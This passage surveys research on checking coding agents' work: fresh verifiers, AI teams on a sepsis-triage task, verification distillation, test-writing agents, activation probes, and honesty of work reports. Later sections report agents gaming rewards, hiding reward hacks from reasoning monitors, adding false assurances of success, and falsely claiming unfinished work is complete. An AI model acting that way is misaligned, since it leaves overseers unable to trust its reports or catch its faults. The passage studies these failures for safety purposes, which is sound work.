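The builder often implemented a subtle rule correctly but never tested it. For example, one service used a key to recognise repeated payment requests, and the key had to be tied to the user rather than to a single login session. The builder's code did this correctly, but its tests would still have passed if a later change broke it. The fresh verifiers sometimes noticed this gap in the tests.

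The result supports verifying in a fresh context, but extra effort could explain part of the gain. The verifiers had a separate budget for writing tests, and the two-stage verifiers also saw altered versions of the program that their first tests had missed. GPT-5.5 used about half as many tokens as the Claude verifier in the same role, so its lower score is weak evidence on whether different companies' models miss different mistakes. The builder's programs were all correct, so the study couldn't measure how often a verifier stops a real mistake.

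In 14 of 15 cases, at least one test from the two-stage Claude verifier failed on a correct program. Many of these failures came from a bug in the researchers' harness, which ran some tests without the inputs they needed. Even with those tests repaired, the verifier would have blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs, while the builder's own tests blocked none.

The software that connects two agents can also record a review as successful when the reviewer received only part of its input. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) reports this failure in a system where a reviewer from a different company raised an important point in 8 of 20 development turns. A harness should therefore confirm that the reviewer received the whole change before counting an approval.

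A reviewer may also approve code because the code resembles an answer from its training data. In the study by Shen and colleagues, Opus 5.5 could often reproduce the developers' fix from the issue text alone. Reviews that relied heavily on such memories accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% for the others. This association may not be causal, because some patches may have been harder to judge.

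### Teams that check less

Adding agents can even reduce the amount of checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how to balance the two goals.

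The teams' programs caught sepsis less often than a single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7, and about 1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models (3 points), so a model's gap on one task did not predict its gap on the other.

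The teams on the sepsis task were less likely to run the whole program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem after noticing it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Each coder looked after its own part, and none took charge of the result. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the news task, where the effect was not significant. The researchers observed the behaviours without controlling them, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

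Ordinary reviews by designated reviewers, other coders or the manager did not reliably help, and instructing the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was both to have the manager write a document stating the safety requirements before dividing up the work and to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file.

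| Arrangement | Sepsis score compared with ordinary team | News score compared with ordinary team |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Safety document | +15.2 points | +5.3 points |
| Safety lead | +26.4 points | +1.5 points |
| Document and lead | +31.8 points | +8.5 points |
| Single agent | +24.1 points | +12.4 points |

These scores are averages over the five Claude models. They measure how a team balanced safety against cost or popularity, so they are only indirect evidence about unfinished code. A program that treated too few patients may have been complete but cheap to run. The finding about testing is more relevant, because people notice a missing connection between two parts, like the one that broke the single agent's game maker, only when they run the whole program.

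Letting the safety lead edit files goes against advice from Sion and April. They argue that a verifier should report faults without repairing them, because a verifier that repairs code becomes a second builder with a builder's incentives. The experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues doesn't settle the disagreement because, unlike the reviewers, their safety lead could edit files and was responsible for the whole system. Either difference could explain why the lead did better.

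## Training agents to find and repair their errors

Training can teach a model to choose better checks and repair more of the errors they reveal. Stopping rules and reviewers can also catch an agent's mistakes, but they don't change the model. Luo and colleagues found that terminal agents' first checks missed almost four in ten wrong candidate solutions, then developed a training method to address this weakness.

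### The problem with copying whole solutions

A common way to improve a small model is distillation, in which the small "student" model learns to reproduce what a stronger "teacher" model wrote while solving tasks. In full-trajectory distillation, the student learns from the teacher's entire run, including the code, the checks and any repairs.

The checks in a teacher's run are suited to the mistakes the teacher makes. If a student often leaves the last day out of a date filter, as in the expense-tracking example, and the teacher never does, the teacher's runs won't show how to catch that error. The student will mostly see checks on code that is nearly right, but when it works alone, it has to check its own code, which has more faults and different ones.

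### Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation

The method that Luo and colleagues propose, Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (SCVD), has the student write the code and the teacher check it:

1. The student works on a task until it has a complete candidate, right or wrong.
2. The teacher takes over with the same conversation and the same files. A temporary instruction tells it to check the candidate, repair any defect and check again.
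3. The task's official evaluator tests the result, and the researchers discard every run that fails.
4. They delete the temporary instruction, because the student won't have it when it works alone.
5. They train the student on the whole run but score it only on the teacher's part. The student's part serves as context.

The last training step minimises the sum of −log *P*(teacher's action | task and everything before it) over the teacher's actions only, so the student is not trained to repeat its own mistakes. Runs in which the student's candidate was already correct stay in the data because they show how to confirm that code works and then stop.

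Luo and colleagues illustrate the behaviour they want with an agent's work on a script that waits for a PostgreSQL database to start and then runs a given command. The agent wrote its own code to split the database's address into parts. Before finishing, it tried an address that included a port number and got an error from PostgreSQL that the database "db:5432" did not exist. The code had treated the host and port as the database's name. The agent replaced that code, then tested that the script kept waiting while the database was unavailable and ran the command once it was ready.

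The researchers trained three Qwen3.5 models on about 7,500 runs each, with GLM-5.2 as the teacher. Both methods used the same tasks, so the comparison isolates the effect of how the researchers constructed the runs.

| Student and benchmark | Before training | Full-trajectory distillation | SCVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 26.59% | 27.72% | 36.33% |
| 27B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.44% | 55.06% | 63.30% |
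| 35B-A3B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 38.20% | 45.32% | 49.81% |
| 9B, SWE-bench Verified | 62.00% | 36.13% | 59.80% |
| 27B, SWE-bench Verified | 70.53% | 64.13% | 72.73% |
| 35B-A3B, SWE-bench Verified | 65.73% | 53.47% | 70.00% |

On Terminal-Bench, SCVD raised scores by 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points over the untrained students and by 4.49 to 8.61 points over full-trajectory distillation. The students had trained on terminal tasks, so SWE-bench Verified, where they fix issues in a different harness, tests how well the training carries over. Full-trajectory distillation lowered all three students' scores on that benchmark. SCVD slightly lowered the smallest student's score and raised the other two by 2.20 and 4.27 points. SCVD may lower scores less partly because it trains on a smaller portion of each run.

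To test whether the student's own mistakes matter, the researchers trained the 9B student on four sets of runs. A different model wrote the candidates in each set, and GLM-5.2 always did the checking and repair. The student scored 33.33% after training on its own candidates, 31.46% and 31.83% with candidates from the two larger Qwen models, and 29.21% with the teacher's. This order is consistent with the idea that the student's own mistakes matter, but each score averages only three runs, and the standard deviations range from 1.4 to 5 points.

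### Better first attempts and better repair

Training on checks could improve a student's work before its first candidate, after it, or both. Luo and colleagues separated these effects by replaying first candidates, as they did in their original study. The averages for the three students on Terminal-Bench are as follows.

| Training | First candidates correct | Net gain from later work | Final solutions correct |
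|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.35% | 19.73 points | 37.08% |
| Full-trajectory distillation | 18.73% | 23.97 points | 42.70% |
| SCVD | 22.84% | 26.97 points | 49.81% |

Of SCVD's average improvement of 12.7 points, about 7.2 came from work after the first candidate and 5.5 from better first candidates. The improvement in first candidates is surprising because training never scored the student on the part of the run where it wrote them. Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to check affects earlier decisions too. A simpler possibility is that the student learned to write better code from the teacher's repairs.

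The net gain from work after the first candidate equalled about 24% of the wrong first candidates before training and about 35% after SCVD, though most wrong candidates still ended up wrong. The increase could come from fewer missed errors, better repairs or both.

On tasks that every version of a student could solve, the trained students took 12–36% fewer turns than before training. They wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as many tokens, but total token costs fell slightly or substantially, depending on the student, because the harness re-sent the conversation fewer times.

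SCVD needs a reliable evaluator for every training task. If the evaluator accepts a stub, the student trains on a run in which the teacher also accepted it. Because the researchers keep only successful runs, the student never trains on one that ends with a statement that part of the work is unfinished.

### Training a tester and a repairer separately

An agent trained with SCVD still writes both the code and the tests, so if it misreads the task, both can be wrong in the same way. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained two agents from the same Qwen model, one to write tests and the other to repair code.

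The Test agent sees the issue and the faulty project, but not the Repair agent's patch. It has five tries to write a test that fails on the faulty code. The harness then freezes that test and runs it on each patch. The Repair agent can revise its patch up to five times but can't edit the test. The run ends when the patch passes. The Repair agent can also submit a failing patch if it thinks the test is wrong.

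One Django issue required an error whenever an argument called `real_apps` had the wrong type. The first patch contained a gap that the test exposed by supplying an empty list:

```python
if real_apps:               # first patch: skips the check for []
if real_apps is not None:   # revised patch: checks [] as well
```

A test that fails on faulty code can still check for the wrong behaviour, so the researchers measured how many tests also passed on the developers' fix. Only 22.2% of the untrained Test agent's attempts failed on the faulty code and passed on the fix. Training the agent to imitate a stronger model raised this to 39.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 62.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 87.8%.

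These differences in quality determined whether the tests helped. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

| Source of the test | Untrained Repair agent | Trained Repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Test agent | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's own tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

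The Repair agent did worse with tests from the untrained Test agent than with no test. A wrong test can reject a correct patch and lead the agent to change it. Bad tests lowered the Repair agent's score by 3.9 points before it was trained and 3.7 points after, so training it gave little protection.

The Test agent improved because of how it was rewarded. It received nothing unless its test failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' fix, and it received the full reward only if the test also correctly separated right from wrong patches in another set. The trivial tests that *MONA* describes would have received no reward. The Repair agent received 0.2 for a patch that passed the visible test but failed the official ones, 1.0 for a fully correct revision, and 1.5 for a correct first patch. Without the first-patch bonus, the share of correct first patches fell from 68.3% to 66.4%,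 perhaps because the agent had less reason to finish the work before asking for feedback.

*The Verification Horizon* warns that tests used as rewards reinforce wrong behaviour whenever they pass wrong code. Tao and colleagues saw a modest effect of this kind. The final score was 70.9% when they trained the Repair agent with generated tests, compared with 72.6% when they used the benchmark's tests.

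A single test may also cover only part of a task. Tests written by GPT-5.6 raised its own score by 4.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, but by only 0.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, where the benchmark's tests raised it by 11.8. Tao and colleagues think the gain was smaller on Pro because its tasks involve more separate behaviours, while each generated test focuses on one. A feature request with five requirements would pose the same difficulty.

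The complete system's gain of 11.4 points over the untrained Repair agent includes the benefit of extra computing for tests and revisions. The Test agent was trained only on Python, and its success rate was 66.7% on Rust projects but 2.4% on Java projects.

### Predicting success from internal activity

A harness could also use a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing text, to decide whether a run needs another check. Mammen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters. The more accurate of their two methods, overall, works like this:

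1. Record the model's internal state at the end of each action, such as a shell command, leaving out the final submission.
2. Average these states over the run and compress the result to 64 numbers.
3. Use runs with known outcomes to fit a simple statistical model that converts the 64 numbers into a probability of success.

Across nine combinations of model and task type, this method's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own words gave 0.45 to 0.70, and a stronger method that tracked how those probabilities changed during a run gave 0.58 to 0.80. The second internal method, which measures how far the model's state moves between steps, was usually less accurate than the first, but one of the two internal methods had the highest AUROC in every combination.

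The tasks were much simpler than building a feature. The models wrote shell commands, database queries and short Python functions, with at most 10 turns per task. The AUROC also pools different tasks, so some of the score may come from recognising easy tasks. Users of proprietary models can't apply the method themselves, because they have no access to the models' internal activity.

A harness could use a predictor like this to determine when to run more tests. Using the predictor's output as a training reward would be riskier, because the model might learn to produce the internal activity that predicts success without writing better code.

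### Rewarding the appearance of care

Written output carries the same risk. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, cite Qwen-AgentWorld, which includes a model trained to predict what a computer will return after a command. The model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. Its scores from a judge model rose, but its accuracy didn't. A coding agent with a similar reward might learn to write that it had checked every requirement carefully, or to add tests that always pass.

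Training that acts directly on a model's written reasoning can backfire too, because the model may learn to leave out whatever lowers its score. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from an existing small run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

| Measure | Change during training |
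|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. If the 26% increase applies to the hacks themselves, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure suppressed the mentions, but it doesn't show that the pressure caused the extra hacking.

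A line in a coding agent's reasoning such as "I'll leave the JSON export as a placeholder" is useful evidence for a monitor. Penalising that line in training could teach the agent to omit it while still leaving the placeholder in the code.

A model's reasoning can also stop matching its work even when training doesn't penalise particular words. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting from its original behaviour. With the penalty, models learned to hack while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. This may be because honest-sounding reasoning was closer to what the original model would have written.

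### Rewarding honest reports of partial work

Smyth and colleagues point out that when an agent can't finish a task, graders may rate an honest partial report below a false claim of completeness, in which case training penalises honesty.

A simple model shows what it would take to reverse this. Suppose a false claim of completion earns 1 if the grader misses it, with probability *a*, and costs the agent a penalty *f* if the grader catches it. An honest partial report earns *h*. Honesty then pays better if

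*h* > *a* − (1 − *a*)*f*

With a miss rate of 0.386 and no penalty for a caught false claim, the reward *h* for an honest partial report must exceed 0.386 to favour honesty. With a penalty of 1, the threshold falls to −0.23, so an honest report earns a higher expected reward than a false claim even when *h* is zero. Setting *h* close to 1 would also favour honesty, but it would leave the agent little reason to finish the task.

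When the reward ignores honesty, training affects honesty unpredictably. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle, starting from a version that often admitted failure and rewarding only correct answers. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. The average share fell only slightly, from 67.7% to 62.8%, so training mostly made the rate vary between runs. Even when the researchers restarted from the same halfway point and changed only the later random sampling, one set of ten continuations ended with rates between 11% and 88%.

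Feng and colleagues made the results more consistent by adding a penalty, applied only to failed answers, for drifting from the model's starting behaviour. With this penalty, the small model solved fewer puzzles, although a larger one improved slightly. The penalty resembles the KL penalty that was associated with misleading reasoning in the hacking experiments. It can preserve honest behaviour only if the starting model already has it, and this model had learned to report failures before the penalty was applied.

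OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to follow its main answer with a separate "confession" that a grader scores only for honesty. Admitting a fault raises that score without lowering the reward for the main answer. In the expense-tracking example, the agent would earn a reward for confessing that JSON export was a stub.

Rewarding the confession separately from the main answer removes a reason to hide faults, but leaves the reward for a misleading main answer in place. A developer would therefore need to see the confession as well as the closing message. The grader also has to recognise an honest confession. If it can't find a stub left in the code, a false claim that everything is complete may score as well as the truth. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025) describes the method as a proof of concept.

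Better detection of false reports would make such rewards more practical. Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Their detector, FaithDetector, uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the record of the preceding work. On 419 of the reports, it scored 93.06% on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to performance on faithful and unfaithful reports. This was about 13 points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims.

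Yang and colleagues propose using this kind of detection as training feedback, but they tested only how well it identifies bad reports. A reward that only penalised false claims might teach agents to write vaguer reports. To encourage disclosure, the grader would also have to check whether the report lists the remaining work.
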